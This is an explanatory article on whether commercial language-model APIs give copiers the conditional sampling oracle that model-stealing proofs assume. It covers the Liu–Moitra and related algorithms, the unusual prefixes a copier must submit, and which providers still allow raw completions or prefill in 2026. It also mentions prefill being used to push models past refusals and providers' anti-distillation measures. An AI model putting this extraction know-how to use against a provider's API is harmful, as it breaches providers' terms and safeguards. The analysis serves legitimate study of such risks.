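# Do commercial language model APIs give copiers a true conditional sampling oracle?

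## What a conditional sampling oracle is and what an API returns

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet and receives text in return. The company keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves.

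Anyone who can send requests to a language model can also save the replies and train an imitation on them. Engineers call this distillation, and providers' terms of service may forbid it. For one class of idealised models, theoretical computer scientists have found a procedure that provably produces a close copy, using a number of requests that stays manageable as the texts get longer. Their proofs assume that the copier can query a conditional sampling oracle, an imaginary black box that answers one type of question without error. A commercial API has its own formatting, settings, filters and prices, and how far the theorems apply to it depends on how closely it behaves like the oracle.

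### Prefixes, distance and rank

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens of a fixed length T. This definition leaves out the architecture, weights and training data, so a copy is good if it produces the same texts with nearly the same probabilities.

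Take a toy model with two tokens, A and B, that writes sequences of four. Its first two tokens are fair coin flips, so AA, AB, BA and BB each open a quarter of all sequences. Such an opening is a prefix (the papers also say "history"), and the tokens after it are the continuation. The toy model picks its last two tokens with these probabilities:

| Prefix | then AA | then AB | then BA | then BB |
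|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AB | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The whole sequence ABBA therefore has probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose a copy of the toy model gives the four continuations of AA the probabilities 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Each differs from the model's probability by 0.05, so the distance is half of 0.20, or 0.10. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no outcome in common. The distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. Here that event is "the third token is A", which has probability 0.80 under the model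 and 0.70 under the copy. A bound on the distance therefore limits how differently two servers can score on any test, which is one reason Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, prefer it for comparing servers that supposedly run the same model.

Small errors add up over a long text. Liu and Moitra prove that if two models' next-token probabilities differ by at most ε/T after every possible prefix, then their distributions over whole sequences of T tokens differ by at most ε. For 1,000-token texts, a copier who relies on this result to get within 0.1 of the original model must match each next-token distribution to within 0.0001.

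Rank describes how much a prefix can matter to what follows. In the table above, the row for AB equals two-thirds of the row for AA plus one-third of the row for BB, and the row for BA is an even mixture of the same two. All four rows are therefore combinations of two rows, so the table has rank 2. If no row were a combination of the others, the rank would be 4. A distribution has rank r if its table of continuation probabilities has rank at most r wherever the sequence is cut into prefix and continuation. For realistic lengths, the tables are too large to write down. With a two-token vocabulary and 100-token sequences cut in the middle, the table has 2^50 rows, more than a quadrillion. But at rank 2, two numbers still summarise everything that a prefix reveals about the rest. The classic low-rank example is the hidden Markov model, an old model of language in which a machine moves at random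 among S hidden states and emits a token at each step. Its rank is at most S.

### The two oracles

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) defines the two kinds of access that the later work builds on. Here h is a prefix of length t, f is a continuation of length T − t, and Pr[f | h] is the probability that the model continues h with f.

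- The conditional sampling oracle takes a prefix h, chosen by the algorithm, and returns a random continuation. Each f comes back with probability Pr[f | h], "independently of all other randomness".
- The exact conditional probability oracle takes both h and f, again chosen by the algorithm, and returns the number Pr[f | h].

Given the prefix AB, the sampling oracle for the toy model returns BA one time in five. The exact oracle returns the probability of BA after AB, 0.20, in a single call. A copier with only the sampling oracle has to estimate this probability by counting, and needs about 1,600 draws for a standard error of 0.01. Rare continuations are harder to estimate, since one with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million draws.

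The algorithm may submit any prefix, including gibberish, half a word, or a sentence that the model would never write itself. Kakade and colleagues also allow prefixes of probability zero, for which the ordinary formula for conditional probability would divide by zero, and they require the oracle to commit to one consistent set of answers in those cases. The draws must also be independent, so a second request with the same prefix gets a fresh draw, unaffected by the first request or by anybody else's traffic.

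Price and colleagues use a version that returns one token at a time. This differs little from returning a whole sequence, because a copier can append each token to the prefix and query again until the sequence is complete. They also study a stronger oracle that returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens after a chosen prefix. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) call this a logit oracle, after the raw scores (logits) from which a model computes its probabilities, and say in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that many APIs support such queries. That fits older APIs better than newer ones. According to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, providers once offered token probabilities widely, but many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

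### Why choosing the prefix matters: noisy parity

Suppose a model writes 41 bits. The first 40 are fair coin flips. The last bit, the label, depends on a secret subset of the 40 positions. It is 1 if the bits in those positions include an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, except that 10% of the time the model writes the opposite. The copier has to find the subset.

This model is very simple as measured by rank. Wherever you cut the sequence, the prefix affects the rest only through the parity of the secret bits so far, so the table has at most two different rows.

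A copier who only collects finished sequences would still struggle to find the secret subset. There are 2^40 possible subsets, about 1.1 trillion. A few hundred samples contain enough information to identify the right one, because it predicts the label 90% of the time while every wrong subset predicts it half the time. But finding it is hard because no other subset of positions shows any correlation with the label. Ordinary linear algebra would find the secret subset if every label were correct, but it fails when 10% are wrong. A large computer could still try every subset of 40 positions, but not of 400, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists for learning noisy parity from passive samples.

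A conditional sampling oracle makes the problem easy for the copier, as Kakade and colleagues point out. The copier submits a 40-bit prefix with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else. If the first position belongs to the subset, the oracle returns the label 1 nine times in ten; otherwise it returns 0 nine times in ten. The copier sends this request 15 times, takes the majority label, and then moves the 1 to the second position. Testing all 40 positions this way takes 600 requests. A vote fails only if the model flips at least eight of the 15 labels, which has a probability of about 0.0034%, so the chance of any mistake in 40 votes is about 0.13%.

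The method fails if either property of the oracle is missing. Any particular 40-bit prefix begins one sequence in 1.1 trillion, so a copier who cannot choose prefixes will practically never see the informative ones. If the server stored its first answer to each prefix and kept repeating it, fifteen requests would give no more information than one. Each position would then be right with probability 0.9, and the copier would recover the whole subset with probability 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

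### Two theorems

The trick for noisy parity works only for noisy parity, and Kakade and colleagues wanted a method for every low-rank distribution. With the exact conditional probability oracle and ordinary samples, their algorithm learns any distribution of rank r over a two-token vocabulary to within a chosen total variation distance, in time polynomial in the rank, the length and the required accuracy. With the conditional sampling oracle, they needed a further condition, which they call fidelity. Roughly, fidelity measures how clearly a modest set of prefixes reveals every way the continuation distributions can differ. Formally, it is a lower bound on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix built from the continuation table. The running time grows polynomially in one over the fidelity. Noisy parity with 10% noise has a fidelity of at least 0.32 by their formula, which is ample.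 Some hidden Markov models have a fidelity that shrinks exponentially, and for those the theorem does not guarantee a polynomial running time. They left open whether the condition can be removed.

Liu and Moitra showed that a copier can use conditional queries to learn any distribution of rank S over sequences of length T from a vocabulary of O tokens. For any η between 0 and 1, their algorithm makes a number of conditional queries polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, and with probability 1 − η it outputs a description of a distribution within total variation distance η of the original. The copier can then generate any amount of text from that description without another query. The obstacle had been that small errors in the learned description can multiply with every token. Their algorithm solves an optimisation problem at each token to pull the estimate back towards the set of plausible distributions,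 so that the errors add instead of multiplying. A result of this form is a stealing guarantee, meaning that a copier can make a copy as close as it chooses with polynomially many queries.

Neither theorem directly covers the models that companies sell. Golowich and colleagues say experiments easily show that modern language models are not close to low rank in the sense defined above. If one draws a few thousand prefixes from such a model, the continuations of one prefix have practically nothing in common with those of another. The rows of the table then barely overlap, no row is a mixture of others, and the rank is about as large as the number of prefixes. However, in an earlier paper, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that matrices of log-probabilities from a wide range of open models are approximately low rank.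 Their later paper proves a stealing guarantee for models with this property.

The newer guarantee requires the average error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error fell only about as fast as 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes roughly a thousand times the rank. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but still regard their guarantee as the first for a class of models that plausibly resembles real ones. It also requires more access than Liu and Moitra's guarantee, because the copier needs log-probabilities after chosen prefixes rather than only samples.

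### One API request from start to finish

A conditional sampling oracle would take a bare sequence of tokens and draw from one fixed distribution. A chat API takes a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the customer's text, and "assistant" for earlier replies. The request also names a model and may include settings such as a length limit. The provider can add its own instructions to the messages, and its servers control which model receives them. Libon and colleagues cite a source leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, according to which the company's API silently inserted made-up tool definitions into the system prompt of some sessions as a defence against distillation.

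The server then wraps the messages in a chat template, a fixed pattern of role markers and special tokens that the model learned in training. The template puts the question about 91 between markers that the customer did not write and ends with one that opens the assistant's turn. Some APIs also let the client write the first words of that turn, which is called prefill. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

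The copier chooses the tokens in the theorems, but an ordinary text request contains characters, which the provider's tokenizer divides into tokens and converts to numbers. The model may therefore receive a different token sequence from the one the copier intended.

Many current models next generate hidden reasoning, which for this question might include trial divisions by 3, 5 and 7. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI returns summaries of this text for its o-series models and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. The prefix for the visible answer therefore includes randomly sampled text that the customer did not choose and usually cannot read in full.

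For each new token, the model computes a logit for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. In theory the weights fix these probabilities, but on real servers they can vary. Price and colleagues sent the same prefix repeatedly to five of Alibaba's Qwen models and got slightly different probabilities back. With two of the three software kernels they tried, the variation appeared only when the server processed the query in one batch with other requests, so other users' traffic can affect the probabilities. Providers may also use compressed weights or other shortcuts that trade a little accuracy for speed.

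A sampling rule chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and truncation rules remove the less likely tokens. Qwen's developers recommend sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens in a vocabulary of 151,643. A provider can also alter the sampling to embed a statistical watermark or to make the output less useful for training a copy.

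The server converts the chosen tokens back into text and returns it, perhaps with some log-probabilities. Safety and copyright filters may first replace part of the answer, and a length limit may cut it short, whereas the oracle always returns a complete continuation. The provider then counts the request toward the customer's quota and bills for it. Libon and colleagues list rate limits, usage quotas and monitoring for coordinated activity among the things that cap how many queries a copier can make. The oracle in the proofs has no such cap, and its queries are free.

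## What the stealing proofs need from the oracle

Chat formatting, hidden reasoning and sampling rules all make an API differ from a conditional sampling oracle, but a difference affects the stealing guarantee only if the proof relies on what the API lacks. Readers can check this in Liu and Moitra's proof because it gives the complete copying procedure, including which prefixes the copier submits, what it does with the replies, and how accurate the replies have to be.

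### Spanning prefixes

No copier can write down the full table of continuations, but low rank lets the algorithm work from a small set of prefixes. For each length, it keeps a set of "spanning prefixes", at most as many as the rank, and describes what follows almost any other prefix as a weighted combination of what follows these.

In the toy model from the previous section, AA and BB can be the spanning prefixes of length two, since the row for AB is two-thirds of the row for AA plus one-third of the row for BB. Suppose the copy has just written AB. Its weights on AA and BB are 2/3 and 1/3, so it gives A a probability of 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.60 as the next token, exactly as the model does. If it then writes A, it adjusts the weights according to the probability each spanning prefix gave that token. The weights become 8/9 on AAA and 1/9 on BBA. The copy then has to convert these into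 weights on the spanning prefixes of length three, so the copier must already have learned what follows AAA and BBA.

A poor choice of spanning prefixes magnifies errors. AA and AB would also span the toy table, but the row for BB would then be three times the row for AB minus twice the row for AA. An error of 0.01 in each of those two rows could become an error of 0.05 in the row for BB. The algorithm therefore looks for a set that can reproduce the rows of the other prefixes under comparison with no weight larger than 2.

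### Three kinds of prefix

The algorithm works through the text one position at a time. At each position the copier submits sampled, extended and spliced prefixes.

Sampled prefixes are openings that the model writes itself. The copier draws many of them, and Liu and Moitra prove that, with high probability, a few of them span nearly all openings of that length, weighted by how often the model writes them. Sampled prefixes look like ordinary model output.

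The copier forms extended prefixes by adding each token in the vocabulary to each spanning prefix of the previous length. It needs all of them for the conversion described above, since any token might come next. But most tokens make no sense after a given prefix. In a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the size of Qwen's, at most 1,000 can have a probability of 0.001 or more, because the probabilities add up to 1. So over 99% of a prefix's extensions end in a token that the model would write less than once in a thousand tries.

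Unlikely tokens can also accumulate in a prefix. When the algorithm chooses spanning prefixes for the next length, it chooses from the extended prefixes as well as the sampled ones. A spanning prefix of ten tokens may therefore consist entirely of tokens that the copier forced. If each had a probability below 0.001, the model would write that prefix less than once in 10^30 attempts. Golowich and colleagues say it is a weakness of the algorithm that it may query some sequences with a probability exponentially higher than the model's probability of writing them.

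Spliced prefixes come from the way the algorithm compares rows. A row has one entry for every possible continuation, which is far too many to compute, so the copier draws some continuations after each prefix under comparison, pools them, and computes the probability of every pooled continuation after each of those prefixes. Liu and Moitra show that a polynomial number of pooled continuations is enough to judge whether one row is close to a combination of others.

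For example, suppose the copier is comparing "The recipe calls for two cups of" with "The jury found the defendant", and that the model continues the second with "guilty on all counts". The copier now needs the probability of "guilty on all counts" after the recipe prefix. If each word is one token, this is the product of four next-token probabilities, and the last three require the copier to submit:

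- The recipe calls for two cups of guilty
- The recipe calls for two cups of guilty on
- The recipe calls for two cups of guilty on all

No ordinary reply would contain these openings. Pairings like this also make up nearly all of the work. If the copier compares 1,000 prefixes and draws the same number of continuations after each, 99.9% of the pairings join a prefix to a continuation drawn after a different prefix. The prefixes in the proof all have the same length, but they can be about unrelated subjects. Because real language models' continuations of different prefixes hardly overlap, almost every pairing would probably produce unlikely prefixes.

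### Turning random replies into probabilities

The pairings require probabilities, but a conditional sampling oracle returns only text. In Claim 4.1 of Liu and Moitra's paper, the copier estimates the probabilities by submitting the same prefix many times and counting how often each token comes first in the replies. With enough independent replies, the estimated next-token distribution is within any chosen total variation distance of the true one, except with a small failure probability that the copier can also choose.

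A copier can estimate the probability of a longer continuation by multiplying next-token estimates, but the estimates have to be consistent. If the copier estimated the same next-token probability twice, got 0.198 and then 0.203, and used one number for one row and the other for the next, it would introduce a difference between the rows that the model does not have. In Lemma 4.6, the copier avoids this by estimating the distribution after each prefix once and reusing the stored estimate whenever that prefix comes up again.

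The stored estimates form a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and one branch for each possible next token. The full tree is exponentially large, but the copier fills in only the parts that a calculation reaches. The copier also draws samples, including prefixes, from this tree by choosing one token at a time according to its own estimated probabilities.

This reuse does no harm because the copier stores an average over many fresh answers. Server-side caching, by contrast, made the attack on noisy parity fail.

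The result is an exact conditional probability oracle, but for a distribution slightly different from the model's. Kakade and colleagues had already shown how to copy a low-rank model over a two-token vocabulary using exact probabilities. Their method is not enough here because the stored distribution is only close to a low-rank one, so the rest of Liu and Moitra's proof deals with the discrepancy.

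### How much error the proof tolerates

Under Definition 4.2 in the paper, two distributions are ε-conditionally close if, after every prefix, their next-token distributions are within total variation distance ε. This includes gibberish prefixes, which many of the copier's queries use.

Claim 4.3 then converts this error per token into an error for whole texts. The model and the copy can generate text in parallel, with their random choices matched as often as possible. If their next-token distributions differ by at most ε/T, they choose different tokens at any given step with probability at most ε/T. The probability that they differ anywhere in T steps is therefore at most ε. This gives the allowance of 0.0001 per token for 1,000-token texts and ε = 0.1. With 500 tokens left to generate, the remaining error is at most 0.05.

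A server would use up the whole allowance of 0.0001 if it replaced the model's chosen token with an unrelated one in just one draw out of 10,000. Collecting more replies would not help, because that reduces random error but not consistent bias.

The proof of Lemma 4.6 does leave some room for such a bias. The copier estimates each token's probability to within ε/(10O), where O is the vocabulary size and ε is now the error allowed per token. Summed over all O tokens and halved, these errors give a total variation distance of at most ε/20. The copier also raises very small probabilities to a minimum value, which adds at most ε/(100O). The remaining 95% or so of ε could cover a systematic difference between the API's distribution and the model's, about 0.000095 per token if ε is 0.0001. This is an inference from the proof's arithmetic, and Liu and Moitra state no theorem about an oracle that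 samples from the wrong distribution.

However, the full theorem requires a much smaller ε than 0.0001. The copy's final error is bounded by 10T times the tenth root of an internal accuracy parameter. For 1,000-token texts, reducing this bound to 0.1 requires a parameter of 10^−50, and the proof requires ε to be smaller still. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so no commercial server would meet this requirement. Liu and Moitra do not specify the polynomials in their proof, which may be far from the best possible. The figure of 10^−50 is a limit on what they have proved, and a real copying attempt might succeed despite much larger errors.

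The strict requirement applies when a bias destroys the low rank. If the API's distorted distribution is itself low-rank, the theorem applies to it directly, and the copier gets a close copy of whatever the API serves. A copier that wants to be within 0.1 of the underlying model on 1,000-token texts could allow 0.05 for its own learning error and 0.05 for the API's distortion, or 0.00005 of distortion per token. This is again an inference from Claim 4.3 and the fact that distances add.

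The proof of Claim 4.3 weights each later error by the probability of reaching it. If "guilty" follows the recipe prefix one time in a billion, even a completely wrong distribution after "The recipe calls for two cups of guilty" adds at most a billionth to the error in the recipe row. Errors after an extended prefix aren't scaled down this way, because the algorithm treats that prefix as a row in its own right. Bad answers to spliced prefixes might therefore do less damage in practice than bad answers to extended ones. This is a guess about how the algorithm would behave, because even an error of a billionth is too large for the theorem's constants.

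### Later theory for inexact answers

A learner that only collects samples can usually ignore a tiny mismatch between the real distribution and the idealised one in the theorem. If the two are within 0.0001 of each other, 100 samples from one can be matched to 100 samples from the other with at most a 1% chance of any difference. Golowich and colleagues explain that this reasoning fails for queries because a model may be close to the idealised one on typical text but very different on strange prefixes. An algorithm that submits strange prefixes will encounter that difference.

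Their algorithm limits how unusual the prefixes can be. It first draws a polynomial number of complete texts from the model. Every later query can use a prefix made up of the beginning of one of these texts, one arbitrary token and a stretch from the middle of another. The copier then reads the log-probability of an arbitrary next token. These prefixes are still unlikely, and an API that rejected them would stop the algorithm. But each contains only one forced token and one join, whereas Liu and Moitra's algorithm can force a token at every step.

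This restriction allows a weaker assumption. In their earlier paper, Golowich and colleagues assumed a model that fits their low-rank description of log-probabilities exactly. The later theorem requires a good fit only on average, over joined texts of this kind, and the underlying algorithm also tolerates small errors in the reported values. The permitted error, which they acknowledge is small, still shrinks polynomially as the text length, vocabulary size and rank grow. As a rough guide, an error of up to x in every logit changes the next-token distribution by at most about x/2. Keeping that change within 0.0001 per token would therefore require logits accurate to about 0.0002.

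Ordinary samples cannot simply replace the logits in this algorithm. Suppose the logits of two tokens are 20 and 0 after one prefix, and 20 and 10 after another. The second token has a probability of about two in a billion in the first case and 45 in a million in the second. A copier who drew 1,000 samples after each prefix would most likely see only the first token, and could not tell the prefixes apart. But the algorithm multiplies logits by weights, and with a weight of 1/20 the second token's probability would be 27% after the first prefix and 38% after the second, a total variation distance of 0.11.

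Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced mostly readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". This suggests that such algorithms can extract something useful without meeting the conditions of the proof. But producing readable stories is much easier than achieving a small total variation distance, and TinyStories-8M is far smaller than commercial models.

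### Five conditions for an API

Liu and Moitra's theorem assumes that the model has low rank, which no API can change. It also assumes the following about access.

The API must accept any prefix. The definition of a conditional query allows every string of up to T − 1 tokens, and the proof relies on this for its extended and spliced prefixes. If the API rejects an extended prefix, the copier has no row for it and doesn't know how the copy should continue after the added token. Tokens that the model almost never writes might be safe to skip, but the proof does not skip them.

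The API must sample its replies from the model's own distribution conditioned on exactly the prefix that the copier submitted. The procedure in Claim 4.1 estimates whatever distribution the API samples from, so any bias in the replies carries over to the stored estimates. The error limits above determine how much bias the rest of the proof can tolerate.

The draws must be independent because Claim 4.1 relies on a Chernoff bound, a standard result that the average of many independent draws is very unlikely to be far from the true value. If a server returned every answer twice, 1,600 replies would carry only as much information as 800. For a token with a probability of 0.20, the standard error would rise from 0.010 to 0.014. A copier could make up for this partial dependence with more queries, but could not estimate the probability at all if the server always repeated its first answer.

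The same model must answer every query, because in Lemma 4.6 the copier multiplies estimates made at different times and never rechecks them. Suppose a provider replaced one rank-S model with another during the copying. If each row came entirely from one model or the other, the combined table could have a rank of up to 2S. If the change happened partway through a row, the copier would multiply probabilities from two models and might get a number that is wrong for both.

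Finally, the API must answer enough queries. The theorem bounds the number by a polynomial, which can still be enormous. The copier needs a batch of replies for every new prefix in the tree, and the learning algorithm repeats its comparisons at each position. A copier who ran out of quota at position 300 of a 1,000-token text would have spanning prefixes for only the first 300 positions and could not generate the rest.

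## Choosing the prefix: completion endpoints, prefill and chat templates

Whether an API lets a client choose any prefix depends on where it puts the client's text. Suppose the copier wants to know which token follows "The recipe calls for two cups of guilty". The server turns each request into one sequence of tokens, which is the model's only input. On a few APIs, that sequence can contain only those eight words. On a chat API, it also contains markers, and perhaps instructions, that the copier did not write. The API may also put the eight words in the user's message when the copier needs them at the start of the model's reply.

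### What the model receives

The table shows the tokens that come before the first sampled token under four kinds of access. The markers are special tokens, which differ between model families.

| Access | Sequence the model sees | What the client sets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw completion endpoint | "The recipe calls for two cups of guilty" | Everything |
| Chat with prefill | marker that opens the user's turn; the user's message; marker that closes it; marker that opens the assistant's turn; "The recipe calls for two cups of guilty" | The user's message and the start of the reply |
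| Chat without prefill | marker that opens the user's turn; "The recipe calls for two cups of guilty"; marker that closes it; marker that opens the assistant's turn | The user's message |
| Chat with a system prompt from the provider | marker that opens the system turn; the provider's instructions; marker that closes it; marker that opens the user's turn; "The recipe calls for two cups of guilty"; marker that closes it; marker that opens the assistant's turn | The user's message |

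On a raw completion endpoint, the copier's text is the prefix, as in the theorems. According to OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its raw endpoint, the client can send the prompt as text or as a list of token numbers. If the client sends no prompt, the server uses the special token that separated documents during training, and the model writes "as if from the beginning of a new document". This gives the copier the ordinary samples that the algorithms also need. One request can hold several prompts and ask for up to 128 completions of each, so the attack on noisy parity, with 15 draws after each of 40 prefixes, would fit in a single request.

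Chat with prefill splits the client's text into a user message and the start of the assistant's reply. If the last message in a request has the assistant role, the reply continues directly from the end of that message, according to Anthropic's API reference. In the example in Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the client's partial reply ends with "it would be green because", leaving Claude to give the reason.

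Prefill comes close to what Liu and Moitra's theorem requires. If the copier keeps the same user message in every request and varies only the start of the reply, all the prefixes begin with the same tokens, and the probabilities of the continuations after each prefix form a row of the model's full table. Choosing some rows of a table cannot raise its rank, so if the model has low rank, its replies to that message do too. The copier could run the algorithm on those replies to get a close copy of how the model answers that message, then repeat the process for another message.

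Anthropic's prefill did not accept every prefix. A prefill could not end in whitespace, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* warns that "As an AI assistant, I " with a space at the end returns an error. Some of the extended prefixes in Liu and Moitra's algorithm end in a space or a line break. Prefill was also unavailable with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons before answering.

Without prefill, a chat client can still write the messages that come before the model's reply. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat endpoint, lists messages with developer, system, user, assistant and tool roles, and a client can include assistant messages that the model never wrote. But the page describes no field that tells the model to continue such a message, so the next sampled token begins a new reply instead of extending the client's text.

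System text is further from the reply. For o1 and newer models, OpenAI uses developer messages for instructions the model should follow whatever the user writes. Anthropic's API has a system field for instructions that apply from the start, and Claude Opus 5 also accepts system messages after a user's turn, subject to placement rules.

The stealing guarantee still holds when the provider adds instructions to every request. The same argument about rows applies, since every prefix now begins with the provider's text. The copier gets a copy of the model with those instructions in place. Like any other customer, it cannot learn how the model behaves without them.

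Text that a provider adds to only some sessions does more harm. Suppose a provider adds text to one session in ten, and two tokens each have a probability of 0.20 without it and 0.30 with it. The probability that a complete reply begins with both tokens is then 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.045. The first token alone has a probability of 0.21, so the second follows it with probability 0.045 / 0.21, or about 0.214. But if a copier prefills the first token in a new session, the second follows with probability 0.21. The two probabilities differ by about 0.004, which is about 40 times the allowance of 0.0001 per token for 1,000-token texts. The made-up tool definitions that Anthropic reportedly inserted into some Claude Code sessions would have this kind of effect.

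### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI has been moving its customers from raw completions to chat for more than three years. In July 2023, *GPT-4 API general availability* labelled the completions API "legacy" and said that OpenAI had no plans to release new models publicly on it. OpenAI replaced the API's older models with babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and retired the old ones on 4 January 2024.

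The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three replacements. It recommends switching to gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini, which are on OpenAI's list of chat models, so customers who did so moved from a raw prefix to a chat template. Four more model names ending in "-completions", including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were due to be retired on 23 October. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker, records that babbage-002 and davinci-002 were shut down on 28 September as planned.

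In mid-November 2026, the endpoint's reference page still listed only the same three models, now retired, and OpenAI had not included the endpoint among the features it planned to close. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. For an ordinary customer, though, the documentation no longer lists a working OpenAI model that accepts a raw prefix.

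Anthropic dropped prefill in a single model generation, Claude 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 5 February 2026 without prefill support, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude API errors* applies the restriction to Claude 4.6 and every later model, as well as to Claude Mythos Preview. A request that ends with a partial assistant message returns an error with the explanation that "The conversation must end with a user message."

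The restriction seems to apply even when other companies serve the models. The user cormierjohn reported getting the same error from Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on the forum of Databricks, a data company that resells access to Claude. This is one user's account, but the wording of the error matches Anthropic's.

Anthropic is retiring the models from before the change. It planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and its *Model deprecations* lists 22 January 2027 as the last day for Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier version of that page said Claude Haiku 4.5 would be retired no earlier than 15 October 2026. If Anthropic keeps Haiku 4.5 after Opus 4.5 is retired, it would be the only one of the three that could still offer prefill on the Claude API.

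Some other companies' APIs have been more permissive. DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba have all offered ways to continue a partial reply. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a manual page for LiteLLM, a tool that connects developers to many providers' models, marks DeepSeek's deepseek-chat as supporting prefill. However, the page's sample response is dated August 2024, so the page is weak evidence about late 2026. Poolside, which makes models for programmers, documents a raw completion endpoint in *Create completion*.

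| Provider and models | What the client can set | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002, davinci-002 | Any prefix, through the raw endpoint, until the planned shutdown on 28 September 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| OpenAI: current chat models, including GPT-6 Astra | Complete messages, with no option to continue a partial reply | OpenAI, 4 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.6 and later, Claude Mythos Preview | Complete messages; prefill returns an error | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
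| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 | Messages and prefill, until 22 January 2027 | Anthropic, 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Messages and prefill, until 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Messages and prefill, until at least 15 October 2026 | Anthropic, early 2026 |
| DeepSeek: deepseek-chat | Messages and prefill | LiteLLM, example from August 2024 |
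| Poolside | A raw prompt | Poolside, undated |

The entries for the 4.5 models are inferred from Anthropic's list of models that reject prefill, which starts with 4.6. Google, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba set their own rules, which may differ from those in the table.

Companies that host open-weight models often provide raw completion endpoints too, because standard serving software includes them. But a copier gains nothing by reconstructing an open-weight model through an API, since anyone can download it. The stealing guarantee is about models whose weights stay private, and the newest private models from the two companies with the most detailed entries in the table accept neither raw prefixes nor prefill.

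Prefill has also been a safety concern, because a client who writes the opening of a reply can push a model towards an answer it would otherwise refuse.

### Asking the model to continue a text

A copier without a raw endpoint can put the recipe sentence in the user's message and add "Continue this text." This common method gives sensible continuations, but they are drawn from the model's distribution after a much longer prefix, which contains the instruction, the sentence, the marker that closes the user's turn and the marker that opens the assistant's. The oracle has to return draws from Pr[f | h], where h is the recipe sentence alone.

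The markers alone change the first token. Many tokenizers store "flour" with a leading space and "flour" without one as different tokens. In a document, the word after "two cups of" usually has a leading space, but a chat reply normally starts without one. So the most likely next token in the document may have almost no chance of opening the reply, even if the same word is most likely in both.

The model can also respond without continuing the sentence directly. Suppose, for illustration, that it continues directly in 80% of its replies, repeats the sentence first in 15%, and asks whether "guilty" is a mistake in 5%. Even if the direct continuations had exactly the right distribution, the total variation distance between the reply's first token and the true next token could be as high as 0.20, which is 2,000 times the allowance of 0.0001. Any chat model that sometimes comments on the text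 will have the same problem.

Discarding replies that don't continue the text directly would fix only part of this problem. A reply that opens with "The recipe" may be repeating the sentence or starting a new one, and the copier can't always tell which. The instruction also keeps influencing the text after the first token. A model told to "Continue this text" may wrap up the paragraph after a few sentences, whereas the same model given only the cookbook text would go on to the next step.

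Anthropic's suggested substitutes for prefill also fail to give a copier samples from the model's own distribution after the copier's prefix. Anthropic recommends either putting instructions in the system prompt, which adds tokens to the prefix, or using structured outputs, which restrict the server to tokens that fit a format the developer specifies.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can measure how far the two distributions differ by computing next-token probabilities for the same sentence with and without the chat template. This comparison isn't possible for a private chat model, because the API returns only the probabilities with the template.

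### Special tokens and prefixes that no message can produce

Chat templates also rule out some prefixes. A model's vocabulary includes special tokens for the beginning of a document, the end of a turn and the change of speaker. If the server turned typed text into these tokens, any user could forge a message from the developer by typing the right markers. Providers therefore have good reason to treat typed markers as ordinary text.

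As a result, a chat client generally cannot produce:

- a document that ends halfway through the sequence and gives way to another;
- a reply with no message before it;
- a user's message that breaks off, with the model left to finish it.

Anthropic's API merges consecutive messages with the same role into one turn, so a client cannot give the model two user turns in a row.

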